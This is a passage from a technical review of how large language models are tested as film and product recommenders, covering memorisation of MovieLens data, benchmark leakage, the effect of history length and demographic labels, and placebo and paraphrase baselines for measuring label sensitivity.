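Di Palma and colleagues conclude, mainly from comparisons within each model family, that models that memorised more also recommend better. Across all nine models, the correlation between memorisation and HR@10, calculated from their figures, is 0.70 for films, 0.26 for users and 0.22 for interactions. With nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the film correlation is barely significant and the other two are not.

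The correlations depend heavily on Llama-3.3 70B, which recovered the fewest users and interactions but had the second-highest hit rate. Excluding it raises the correlation for users from 0.26 to 0.96, so the result can't settle the question. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that memory causes the accuracy, because larger models tend to be better at both recalling the dataset and predicting taste.

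GPT-4o's hit rate was also three times that of the best conventional recommender, but weak baselines probably explain more of this lead than memorized data does. The best conventional system's NDCG@10 was only 0.036, compared with 0.283 in Di Palma and colleagues' ChatGPT study, which used a smaller MovieLens set. The language models' scores were much closer to each other, at 0.195 for GPT-4o and 0.182 for ChatGPT-4 in the other study.

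### Much lower recall of users' records

In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether an outsider can tell whose data is in a recommender's prompt. To rule out memory from training as an explanation, they gave models all but the last of a user's interactions and asked for the last one. On MovieLens-1M, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 0.03 percent of the time, Mistral 0.18 percent and GPT-OSS 120B 0.22 percent. A random guess from 3,700 films would be right about 0.03 percent of the time. On two Amazon datasets, one of books and one of beauty products, they measured no recall.

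Much of the difference between these figures and a hit rate of 0.69 comes from the scoring. In Di Palma and colleagues' recommendation test, each user had an average of about 33 held-out films, and a match with any of them counted. GPT-4o's first recommendation was a match for 28 percent of users. The chance of matching one particular film would be about a thirty-third of that, or 0.8 percent. The same calculation gives 0.2 percent for Llama-3.1 8B. Recall of 0.03 to 0.22 percent is therefore no better than an ordinary recommender might achieve without any memory of the user.

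The scoring can't explain the gap in the interaction test, where Llama-3.1 8B named the next film 3.8 percent of the time, but the cue may matter. Di Palma and colleagues gave the model the user's ID number, which the file uses to identify people, while He and colleagues describe showing it only the earlier interactions. A model might have stored rows of numbers from the ratings file without being able to connect them to film titles. Most recommendation tests supply titles and no ID, so He and colleagues' result is the better guide to them. However, they didn't test GPT-4o, which had the highest interaction recall.

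Both studies can be right about the main point, because GPT-4o could have memorized nearly every film title in MovieLens without memorizing who watched any of them. The catalogue has fewer than 4,000 lines, and most of its titles also appear all over the web. The ratings file has a million lines of numbers that mean nothing outside the dataset.

Later work supports this distinction. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to tell real MovieLens titles from invented ones. Their accuracy was 0.92 to 0.94, where guessing would give 0.50. For user and rating records, it was between 0.51 and 0.53. The researchers acknowledge that the model may just recognise real film titles without having memorised MovieLens. Replacing the invented titles with real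 films from the same years that are missing from MovieLens would help separate the two explanations.

They also used an automated method to recover records. With it, they recovered up to 18 percent of the film entries from the 1-billion-parameter model and 26 percent from a 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 2 and 3 percent in the earlier study. For users and ratings, they recovered less than 0.1 percent, while the earlier study reported 6 to 13 percent for the same models. Three researchers worked on both studies, but the newer paper doesn't resolve the contradiction. It suggests that models fail to keep track of ID numbers because they split them into fragments, but that wouldn't explain the higher figures in the earlier study.

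The earlier film figures are therefore best read as minimums, and the earlier user figures for small models are doubtful. Only one study has tested whether GPT-4o memorized data for a sizeable share of users, so that question remains open.

### Which memories would distort a test of labels

Knowledge of the MovieLens catalogue can raise hit rates on every prompt, labelled or not, for example by steering the model towards titles in the dataset. Most of this advantage should cancel out when paired prompts are compared. It could still create a gap between groups, because the models knew popular films better, so predictions would improve more for groups with more mainstream tastes.

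If a model had memorized individual users' records, this could distort the measured effect of the demographic label. MovieLens-1M allows 294 combinations of gender, age band and occupation, or about 20 users per combination on average. For example, 100 users might have seen all five films in a prompt, but adding "a 25-34 year old male clerk" might narrow them to one or two. The label would then help the model find the right record, and the hit rate would rise even if the model had learned nothing about the tastes of young male clerks.

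The distortion can also lead a tester to conclude wrongly that labels are useless. If a model recognised the user from the history alone, it would already have the answer, so adding the label would not improve its prediction.

Models may also have memorised group averages, a third possibility that none of these studies tested. A model could have learned these from published tables of women's and men's favourite films in MovieLens without retaining any single user's record. This would especially help it on the entropy test, which scores predictions of a group's choices.

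When a language model is trained to make recommendations, memorising its training data can help some users more than others. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on Amazon purchases. It suggested items that had directly followed one of the user's purchases in the training data more often than a recommender not built on a language model did. In five of six settings, its relative advantage over that recommender was larger for users whose next purchase fitted such a pattern. If the same happened with films, a group with few users in the training data might benefit less, because the model would have fewer of their habits to memorise.

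Memorisation can also make recommendations more uniform. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained a Llama model on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei. Given 193,815 different headlines, the model produced 20,689 distinct next headlines, compared with 101,026 among the readers' most common next choices. It produced one partly garbled headline 25,840 times. A film recommender that repeated memorised favourites in this way would give similar lists for paired prompts, so its label sensitivity would look low for reasons unrelated to fairness.

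In both studies, researchers deliberately trained models on the data, so the results show what effects memorised records can have but not how much of the MovieLens data GPT-4o has memorised.

### Leaking the data on purpose

In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaked benchmark data can inflate scores. They trained the open model Vicuna-7B on a random tenth of MovieLens-1M, including some of the test data. They then built the same recommenders on the original and the contaminated model. They scored each recommender by AUC, the chance that it ranks an item the user liked above one the user didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

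| Recommender | AUC, original model | AUC, contaminated model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.704 | 0.880 | +25.0% |
| BinLLM | 0.738 | 0.846 | +14.6% |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.723 | 0.823 | +13.9% |

TALLRec relies on the language model alone. The other two also use patterns in other users' choices, which may be why they gained less.

The gains are too large to come only from memorising a tenth of the test data. Even if TALLRec ranked every leaked example perfectly, its AUC would rise only to about 0.76. Either the leak also taught the model general patterns in MovieLens, or most of the test examples had leaked. The second explanation fits the breakdown of the MovieLens results better, because the gain was 29.3 percent on leaked user-film pairs and only 2.6 percent on unseen pairs. The size of the inflation therefore depends heavily on how much of the test data the model has seen, which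 outsiders don't know for commercial models.

Contamination doesn't always raise scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on six unrelated datasets instead, the three recommenders' AUC on MovieLens fell by 12 to 26 percent. With a mixture of MovieLens and unrelated data, the changes for seven recommenders ranged from −11.7 to +6.3 percent. When they repeated the mixed test with BinLLM on larger and newer models, scores fell slightly for the two Llama models, by 2.3 percent with 8 billion parameters and 1.4 percent with 70 billion, although they describe the MovieLens scores as inflated across model families.

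The original Vicuna model may also have seen MovieLens in its earlier training, which would make the measured inflation too small.

One of their examples also shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of memory. A user has watched the first two *Star Wars* films, and the held-out film is *Return of the Jedi*. The contaminated model recommended it, while the original model suggested *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. But anyone who knows the series could guess *Return of the Jedi*. For the same reason, their untested idea of discarding very confident predictions would remove some obvious answers along with memorised ones.

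Zhang and colleagues didn't include demographic labels. A follow-up could train one copy of a model on users' histories alone and another on the same histories plus each user's demographics. Giving both copies the same paired prompts would show how much a leak changes the apparent value of a label.

### Checks a tester can run

The cleanest check is to test a model on choices people made after its release. *Ocean4Rec* (2026), a test of video-on-demand recommendations, built user profiles from viewing up to 31 March 2026 and scored the recommendations on viewing from 1 to 27 April. A model released before April can't have trained on the April viewing data.

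Accuracy could also fall on newer data because that data is harder to predict, so the test needs a control. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) used two specialised forecasting models whose training data ruled out a leak. On search-trend data, their errors changed by less than 2 percent, while two language models' errors rose by about 13 percent after their knowledge cutoff. For films, the control could be a conventional recommender. The test should also report separate results for older films that people watched recently, since a model may do badly on new releases only because its training data didn't cover them.

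Such a test stops being valid as soon as developers train new models on the data. Suitable data is also hard to find. Saha and Choudhury note that few datasets combine detailed behaviour with demographics.

If only MovieLens is available, the tester can alter the records. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) took a similar approach with general knowledge, generating future facts that no model could have seen, and found that models performed worse on them. Wholly invented users wouldn't work as well here, because they have no real choices to predict. It is better to keep the real held-out film and replace a few films in the user's history with close equivalents. Accuracy should then fall only slightly if the model relies on taste, but much more if it relies on recognising the record.

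Researchers can also alter the demographic label, for example by moving a user to the next age band. This should have little effect if the model uses the label as a rough guide to taste, but if the label helps the model find stored records, even such a small change could make it retrieve the wrong user's record.

Another option is to repeat the experiment on a second dataset. He and colleagues measured no recall on the Amazon data, so those sets look safer than MovieLens, at least for the models they tested. Last.fm also includes demographics, and ChatGPT-4 came closer to the best conventional recommender there than on MovieLens. If remembering film ratings gave it a large advantage, we would expect the opposite. But the older Last.fm sets have also been public for years, so MovieLens and Last.fm could both be contaminated even if their results agree. Private logs such as Nikkei's are much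 less likely to have leaked, but other researchers can't obtain them to repeat the test.

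## How much history the model is given

A demographic label may help most when the prompt contains no other information about the person, and may add little when the prompt also lists 50 films the person has watched. Testing this would require varying the length of the history and measuring the label's benefit at each length. No known study has done this with a chat model and real film or music histories, but several have tested parts of it.

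### When the model has only a label

*Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* tests demographic labels on their own. Its prompts describe the user only by a label, such as "a girl" or "a German", whereas FaiRLLM's prompts always named a singer or director too. The researchers gave small Gemma and Llama models a catalogue of 500 highly rated films or 500 acclaimed songs, asked them to pick and rank 20, and repeated every request five times.

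For the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, adding a label replaced about eight of the 20 films and three of the 20 songs on average. The paper does not compare neutral lists from different runs, so some of this change may be random. Labels changed both lists more in the 1-billion and 12-billion versions. The researchers think the smallest model followed the instructions poorly, while the largest gave the label too much weight.

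Some changes followed stereotypes. Action films made up 35 percent of the 4-billion-parameter model's neutral lists, 41 percent of its lists for "a boy", 32 percent for "a male", 18 percent for "a female" and 15 percent for "a girl". The neutral lists were much closer to the male ones, so adding a female label changed the lists more than adding a male one. The test had no held-out films to compare the lists with, so it can't show whether the change suited women and girls.

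Western films made up 91 percent of the 12-billion-parameter model's neutral lists, and the paper also concludes from this that models favour Western films. But a catalogue of the highest-rated films on IMDb is probably mostly Western, and the paper doesn't give its Western share. If that share were 90 percent, picking films at random would give nearly the same result.

One of the paper's tests comes close to giving the model a history by describing the user as an action movie fan. With that description, most labels changed the 12-billion-parameter model's list less, and the drop was especially large for "girl". The researchers conclude that relevant context reduces bias. However, naming a genre also leaves fewer films to choose from. Two random lists of 20 films share 0.8 films on average if they come from a catalogue of 500, but four if they come from 100 action films. Part of the extra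 overlap between the lists with and without a label could therefore arise even if the label influenced the model as much as before.

### Turning a label into a viewing history

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon (2025), in *In-context Learning for Addressing User Cold-start in Sequential Movie Recommenders*, tested whether demographics can improve predictions for new users. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a new user's demographics and ten examples from other users, each pairing a person's demographics with the first film they watched. The model then invented five films that the new user might watch. The paper illustrates this with a mystery called *Emerald City Glitch*, for a 40-year-old female programmer.

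The films don't need to exist, because Recformer, the recommendation program, reads descriptions of films rather than looking them up in a catalogue. It received the invented films followed by any real ones, then ranked the held-out film against 100 others. The table shows how often that film ranked in the top 20 on MovieLens-1M. Random ranking would give a rate of 0.20.

| Real films in the history | No invented films | Invented, random examples | Invented, examples from similar users |
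|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.505 | 0.516 |
| 1–5 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 6–10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 21–30 | 0.766 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 31–100 | 0.753 | 0.614 | 0.596 |

On Amazon's own streaming data, the best version raised the figure from 0.730 to 0.777 for users with no history and from 0.646 to 0.745 for users who had watched one video. Results were mixed for users who had watched five or more videos. This is roughly what we would expect if demographics matter less as history grows.

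The evidence that demographics caused the gains is weak, though. Recformer needs some input, so for users with no history the comparison version received one random film, which could easily skew its predictions. The ten examples given to the generator may also have helped by showing what people tend to watch first. Random examples worked almost as well as examples from similar users, which fits this explanation. Running the generator with the same examples but no demographics for the new user would test it.

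The MovieLens groups are also small and contain different people. Most scores for users with one to five films are multiples of 0.05, which suggests a group of about 20, so the rise from 0.300 to 0.600 would be a change from six users to 12. Scores were higher for users whose only input was a random film (0.382) than for users with one to five real films (0.300). Scores also depended on how the films were combined. When Recformer processed the invented films one at a time and averaged the results, every MovieLens score for users with no history fell below 0.382.

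### Whether more history raises accuracy

Studies that vary the number of items disagree about whether accuracy rises, levels off or falls:

- **Rises.** *Multi-Grained Patch Training for Efficient LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) trained a language model to recommend films from MovieLens-1M. The hit rate for lists of 20 improved substantially as the history grew.
- **Rises, then falls.** In *HistLLM* (2025), TALLRec was most accurate with three items on one film dataset and eight on Netflix data. HistLLM, a system designed to compress long histories, peaked at five and ten.
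- **Stays level.** Chauhan (2026), in *Less is More*, gave four untrained models the last 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 office products that a person had bought. The average quality score was 0.19 with five items and 0.18 with 50.
- **Falls.** *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model became worse at telling suitable items from unsuitable ones as the raw history grew, on MovieLens-1M and two Amazon datasets.

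Training may explain some of the disagreement, because a model trained on long histories can learn which parts to use. It can't explain all of it, since TALLRec is also trained and performed best with three items on one dataset. Chauhan's measure is coarse, too. It mostly counts the words that the predicted and actual products share, and with 50 users, it could easily miss an improvement of 0.03, about 15 percent of the score.

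The choice of items may matter as much as their number. In CFaiRLLM, choosing the ten films at random rather than by rating or date changed the recommendations more than any label did. Recent items should reflect current taste, but they can be a noisy sample, as *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) warns about a listener's most-played tracks from a single week. In MovieLens, recent films are also the ones a user rated recently, not necessarily the ones they watched recently.

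In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) had eight models predict a user's ratings from a fixed history of five items. The prompts gave a description of each item and the user's rating of it, with or without the user's written review. For films, the models did better when the five items were similar to the film whose rating they had to predict. *Memory Assisted LLM for Personalized Recommendation System* (2025) applies the same idea by searching a growing history for the most relevant items and putting only those in the prompt.

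Adding reviews improved the ranking of predicted ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. For several models, five dissimilar films with reviews were more useful than five similar films without them. The number of items is therefore a poor measure of how much a prompt reveals about someone's taste.

### Removing rating habits and item quality

Predicting a rating doesn't necessarily require knowledge of personal taste. In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) gave models a person's ten most recent ratings and had them predict another. ChatGPT's typical error on MovieLens-1M was 1.01 stars, compared with 0.97 for always predicting the film's average rating and 1.02 for always predicting the user's own average. A model could therefore roughly match ChatGPT by knowing only how highly a film is rated on average or how generously a person usually rates.

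Ryu and Yanaka's tests included newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. For books and recipes, the average of a user's five past ratings still predicted the next rating better than the models did, even when the models were given reviews. Most ratings in those datasets were close to the maximum.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PerRecBench, a benchmark built to remove both shortcuts. It uses Amazon ratings of books, clothing, electronics and kitchen products. Each question concerns two to four people who bought the same product at about the same time, and the model has to rank them by how much they liked it. Knowing that the product is good doesn't help, because everyone in the group bought it.

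The correct order is based on each person's rating minus their own average, to account for rating habits. Suppose Olga averages 4.8 stars and gives a kettle 4, while Peter averages 2.5 and gives it 3. Olga's relative rating is −0.8 and Peter's is +0.5, so Peter ranks first even though he gave fewer stars.

The PerRecBench score is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Random ranking averages 0, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The 19 models' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ordered about 59 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Tan and colleagues varied the prompts, lower error in predicting ordinary ratings was only weakly related to higher PerRecBench scores. These models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

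Even these scores may overstate the models' knowledge of taste. Someone whose average is 4.9 can rate a product at most 0.1 above it, while someone whose average is 2.1 can rate it up to 2.9 above. The prompt includes each person's average, so a model might beat guessing just by ranking the people with the lowest averages first. The benchmark's main results don't include this baseline.

PerRecBench varied the number of past purchases in the prompt from one to 16. With one purchase, adding worked examples from other people helped noticeably, but this benefit shrank as the history grew. PerRecBench didn't test demographic labels, but they also provide indirect information about a person, so they may also help less as the history grows.

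### What else changes when the history grows

A longer history gives the model more information about the user. It also makes the prompt longer, leaves fewer users who qualify for the test, and reveals more about the user's demographics. Any of these could change how much the demographic label appears to help.

In Chauhan's experiment, prompts grew from an average of 288 tokens (words or parts of words) with five products to 2,371 with 50. The extra text might distract the model enough to cancel out the value of the extra products. Researchers can partly separate the two effects by replacing the history with a short summary, as *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (2024) does with MovieLens ratings, although a summary also omits some information. In Ryu and Yanaka's experiment, adding reviews lengthened the prompts but improved the predictions, so a longer prompt doesn't always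 make predictions worse.

Only 189 of the 89,489 people in Chauhan's data had bought at least 51 office products, enough for a 50-item history and one held-out item. The average was 7.9 products per person. Chauhan tested the same 50 people at every history length. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to unusually heavy buyers. If a study instead tests everyone with five-item histories but only heavy users with 50-item histories, a change in accuracy may reflect the change in people.

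A user's history can also reveal the demographics that a label would state. *ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests about promoting entertainment, includes tests of whether models can infer users' demographics from their film histories. GPT-5.5 chose the right answer from four options 42 percent of the time, while a much smaller model trained on the benchmark reached 67 percent. There were only 89 film questions, but the difference suggests that the histories contain demographic clues that GPT-5.5 missed. A label could therefore still help a model that misses them.

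### A crossed experiment on travel

Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, tested every history length with and without demographics, but for travel rather than films. They used phone location records from 1,000 residents of Shenzhen. A model, GPT-5.5 according to the methods section and GPT-5 according to the abstract, ranked 100 places where each person might go next. The label stated the person's age, gender, occupation and income. This is how often the model ranked the right place first:

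| Earlier days in the history | Without label | With label | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.2% | −0.4 |
| 1 | 7.1% | 6.3% | −0.8 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 10.6% | −0.1 |
| 6 | 18.5% | 19.0% | +0.5 |

History more than tripled the model's accuracy. The demographic label changed the model's first choice for 28 percent of people but made no statistically significant difference to accuracy at any history length.

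The "0" row still includes the person's movements earlier that day. When Wang and colleagues removed these too in a test of 500 people, the model was right 2.6 percent of the time without the demographic label and 2.4 percent with it, compared with 1 percent for guessing. The label didn't help even when the model was given only the person's location, although accuracy was so low that a small benefit would be hard to see.

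This result may not carry over to films. About 55 percent of the correct destinations were places the person had already visited that week, so the history often contained the answer. When the destination was new, the model was right only 0.4 percent of the time. In MovieLens-1M, the held-out film never appears in the history, so a label could help more. Music is more like travel, because people replay songs.

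### Measuring the label's benefit at each length

A film version of the experiment could work as follows:

1. Select 500 women and 500 men who have each rated at least 51 films.
2. Hold out each person's latest film and mix it with 49 equally popular films that they haven't rated. Keep these 50 candidates and their order the same in every prompt.
3. Build histories from the last 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 films before the held-out one, so that each longer history contains all the shorter ones.
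4. Run every history with and without a label that states only the person's gender.
5. Subtract the neutral hit rate from the labelled hit rate at each length, and resample users to estimate the uncertainty.

The demographic label must not include hints about taste. *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes demographic requests in a benchmark based partly on MovieLens-1M. In one example, a philosophy professor asks for films about moral dilemmas. That request can't show what the occupation adds, because it also describes the films the person wants.

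The numbers in this table are invented. The last column shows how often a separate program, trained on other users, correctly guesses the person's gender from the history.

| Films in the history | HR@10, neutral | HR@10, labelled | Label's benefit | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | +0.04 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | +0.02 | 65% |
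| 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 80% |

With no history and no label, the model does no better than chance, because the candidates are equally popular. The gender label alone gives a hit rate of 0.26, which is higher than with one watched film (0.24) but lower than with five (0.31). Once the model is given 20 films, adding the label does not improve its predictions.

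The uncertainty in the benefit depends on how many users' results change. Suppose that, with no history, adding the label turns 100 misses into hits and 40 hits into misses. The benefit is 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.012, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If, with a 50-film history, the label turns 30 misses into hits and 40 hits into misses, the benefit is −0.01 with a standard error of about 0.008, which could easily be due to chance.

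The neutral hit rate also drops slightly between 20 and 50 films. To test whether prompt length is responsible, the experimenter could add irrelevant text to the 20-film prompts until they are as long as the 50-film ones. If the hit rate falls by the same amount, length is a likely cause.

Requiring users to have rated 51 films limits the results to fairly active users. Everyone in MovieLens-1M has rated at least 20 films, so a second version with histories of up to 15 films could use the whole dataset. If the label's benefit falls at the same rate in both versions, restricting the first to active users probably doesn't explain the decline.

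The benefit might disappear because the history reveals the person's gender, or because it reveals individual tastes that make gender irrelevant. The table alone can't distinguish these explanations. To test them, the experimenter could divide users by whether their gender is easy or hard to guess from their 50-film histories, and keep the same groups at every history length. If the benefit disappears only in the easy group, the history is probably replacing the label. If it shrinks just as much in the hard group, individual taste is the better explanation. The hard group's results could also reveal harm that is not visible in the average. For a woman whose history looks like a typical man's, the label may lower accuracy by steering the model towards films that other women like.

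## Telling the effect of a label from the effect of rewording

Some of the change that follows a demographic label may be prompt noise, as FaiRLLM's body-type labels suggested. To find out how much comes from the label's meaning, an experimenter needs a baseline measurement of how much the list changes after an edit that should not matter.

### Placebo cues

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea of a placebo from drug trials. The researchers asked four models multiple-choice questions, using prompts that described an imagined person with one of nine kinds of detail. Four kinds point to a culture: country, name, favourite food and the word for a relative. The other five served as placebos: a disease, a hobby, a programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 examples, such as sushi, bratwurst and tagine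 for food, and they worded each prompt in five ways.

The test used 50 questions from each of four datasets. Answers should depend on culture in EtiCor, which covers regional etiquette, and in CALI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another for American and Indian readers. Culture should not affect answers to the science questions in MMLU, an exam benchmark, or the everyday moral judgements in ETHICS. The full test required 270,000 answers from each model.

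A model that used the details sensibly would vary its answers most when a cultural detail came with a cultural question, and hardly at all otherwise. GPT-4 came closest to this. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural details. On the science questions, naming a country or a food changed up to 15 of Llama's 50 answers. "India" changed seven and "biryani" 14, although the researchers had chosen biryani to represent India. When asked whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses, Llama answered no for someone learning the programming language Java but yes for someone learning Groovy, because in the Groovy case it judged the grammar of the sentence.

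The researchers note that diseases and hobbies correlate weakly with region, so not all the placebos were inert. In the published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues add that some of the supposedly neutral datasets contain culturally sensitive questions, and they limit their doubts about cultural prompting to models that are unstable under arbitrary cues. All four models are old, so the test is now useful mainly for its design.

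*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) had already tested seven models on seven datasets and found that demographic prompts could improve predictions, but that the result depended strongly on the wording and the model family. The placebo test added a way to measure the effect of wording. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) have since made the principle more explicit by requiring, according to Fröhling and colleagues, that details irrelevant to the task not affect a model's performance.

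### The amount of change and its direction

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, but a label and a placebo can change them by the same amount and still have different effects. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), Schäfer, Combs and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate the offensiveness and politeness of texts on a five-point scale. Some prompts stated a person's gender, race, age, occupation and education. Others stated height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys.

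The demographic prompts changed the ratings by 0.16 to 0.25 points on average, and some placebo prompts changed them by more. But the effect of the demographic prompts varied with the group they named. Claude's politeness ratings changed by 0.16 points for people aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65, whereas no particular zodiac sign or house number stood out among the placebo prompts. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic details have the more systematic effect. They ran each experiment only once and did not test the differences for significance, but with over 1,200 ratings in each of those two age groups, a difference of 0.10 points is probably not due to chance.

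A test on films should compare the overlap between lists and also a measure that shows the direction of the change, such as the share of each genre. Suppose a paraphrase replaces one film in each woman's list of ten with a random film, while the label "female" always replaces one with a romance. The overlap with the neutral list is 9/11, or 0.82, in both cases. A tester who compared only overlaps would wrongly conclude that the label had the same effect as the paraphrase, because overlap doesn't show that the label added a romance to every list.

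*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of both changing a demographic label and rewording. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent, or about seven fewer answers.

They then made the comparison stricter by having a language model write paraphrases that changed the same share of the text as the gender swap did. Matching the share matters because larger edits change more answers. On one question about patient care, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when it altered 60 percent. Comparison with a heavy paraphrase would therefore hide the effect of almost any label, while comparison with a very light one could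 make a harmless label seem to have a large effect.

Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to repeat an earlier study of how two Llama models respond to patients' gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests were significant, and none of those five concerned gender. But the researchers had just 100 patient descriptions and used a strict significance threshold to account for the many tests, so they could easily have missed small effects.

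Their method can detect a clear effect. In a second experiment, they gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 38 percent. Yet the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the probabilities were usually too far from 50 percent for such a shift to alter the answer.

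### Choosing a baseline for film lists

Several baselines are possible, and each rules out a different explanation for a changed list:

| Second prompt | What a change in the list would reflect |
|---|---|
| The same prompt again | random variation in the model's output |
| A paraphrase with as many changed words as the label | sensitivity to wording |
| A meaningless detail, such as a house number | sensitivity to any added detail about the user |
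| Another person's demographic label | the content of the label, with its form unchanged |

Repeating the same prompt is the easiest check, and it can reveal a lot of noise. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) cites overlaps of only 0.50 to 0.61 between repeated requests for brand recommendations from commercial chat services. An overlap of 0.55 between a neutral and a labelled list would therefore be no evidence of a label effect. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but may not remove it, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias in emergency care, ran 500 identical prompts twice at that setting to measure what remained.

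*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) subtracts this noise directly. Its score is the overlap between lists for different personas minus the overlap between repeated lists for the same persona. However, it compares personas using all ten repetitions but measures repeatability by splitting them into two sets of five. Lists built from fewer repetitions are probably less stable, so the score may understate the persona's effect.

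Repeating the same prompt shows how much a model's answers vary at random, but this is not enough to separate the effect of a label from the effect of rewording. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase must also keep the meaning. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports an overlap of only 0.135 between brand lists when the new wording added a constraint such as a place. A request for "films" and one for "films to watch with children" should give different lists, so comparing them does not measure the effect of rewording alone.

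Wang and colleagues used the last kind of baseline in their travel experiment. For 800 people, they tested the model with the person's own demographic label and with another person's. The model's first choice was right 20.4 percent of the time with the correct label and 15.0 percent with someone else's. The form of the label stayed the same, so the model must have used its content, even though the correct label did not measurably improve accuracy over no label. An equivalent test on films would label some women "male" and some men "female".

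A tester can also vary the wording of the label itself. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to describe a person's group, from "a Hispanic woman" to a name such as "Ms. Garcia". *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 models with two quite different prompt formats. If a label changes the predicted films in only one format, the format is probably part of the cause.

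For recommendation lists, a simple score would compare two overlaps for each user:

extra change = overlap(neutral, paraphrase) − overlap(neutral, labelled)

The score is positive when the label changes the list more than a paraphrase does. If a user's neutral list has an overlap of 0.82 with the paraphrased list and 0.67 with the labelled one, the score is 0.15. The experimenter can average the score over all users and resample the users to estimate the uncertainty.

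### A recommender that can only name films in the catalogue

In November 2026, three researchers at Istanbul Technical University published *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, an experiment with both label and paraphrase comparisons. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, training it further on users' film choices from MovieLens-1M. They counted ratings of four or five stars as choices and kept the 4,995 users with at least 22 of them. The model received ten films from a user's history and recommended ten more. The researchers held out the last film each user had rated highly.

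In each pair of prompts, one was neutral and the other stated a gender or an age group (under 35, or 35 and over). The researchers set the temperature to zero and restricted the model to films in the MovieLens catalogue.

Without this control, malformed lists could be mistaken for label sensitivity. Suppose the neutral list has ten titles and the labelled list stops after the first eight. The overlap is 0.8, even though the model chose no new films. Spelling differences also lower the overlap. If two lists share nine titles and the tenth is "Matrix, The" in one and "The Matrix" in the other, comparing exact titles gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. If such errors happened more often with one group's label, they would also create a difference in measured overlap between groups.

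*To Generate or Discriminate?*, by Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, makes a related point about demographic prompting in general. Generating an answer is harder than recognising one because there are so many possible outputs, so a poor result may reflect the task's design rather than bias.

The control uses a tree of all the titles in the catalogue. When the model starts a title, it can choose only word fragments that begin some title in the tree. After "Toy", for instance, it can choose only fragments that continue a catalogue title starting with "Toy". It can end the title only when it has written a complete title from the catalogue. The researchers also changed the training so that, within a title, the model learned to pick the right fragment from those the catalogue allows.

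| Version of the model | HR@10 | Lists with exactly ten titles | Titles outside the catalogue | Repeated titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 7.47% | 0.06% | 2.08% | 3.12% |
| Same model, restricted to the catalogue | 7.43% | 0.02% | 0 | 4.86% |
| Trained with the catalogue restriction | 9.89% | 100% | 0 | 10.56% |
| Also trained on varied wordings | 10.67% | 100% | 0 | 8.01% |

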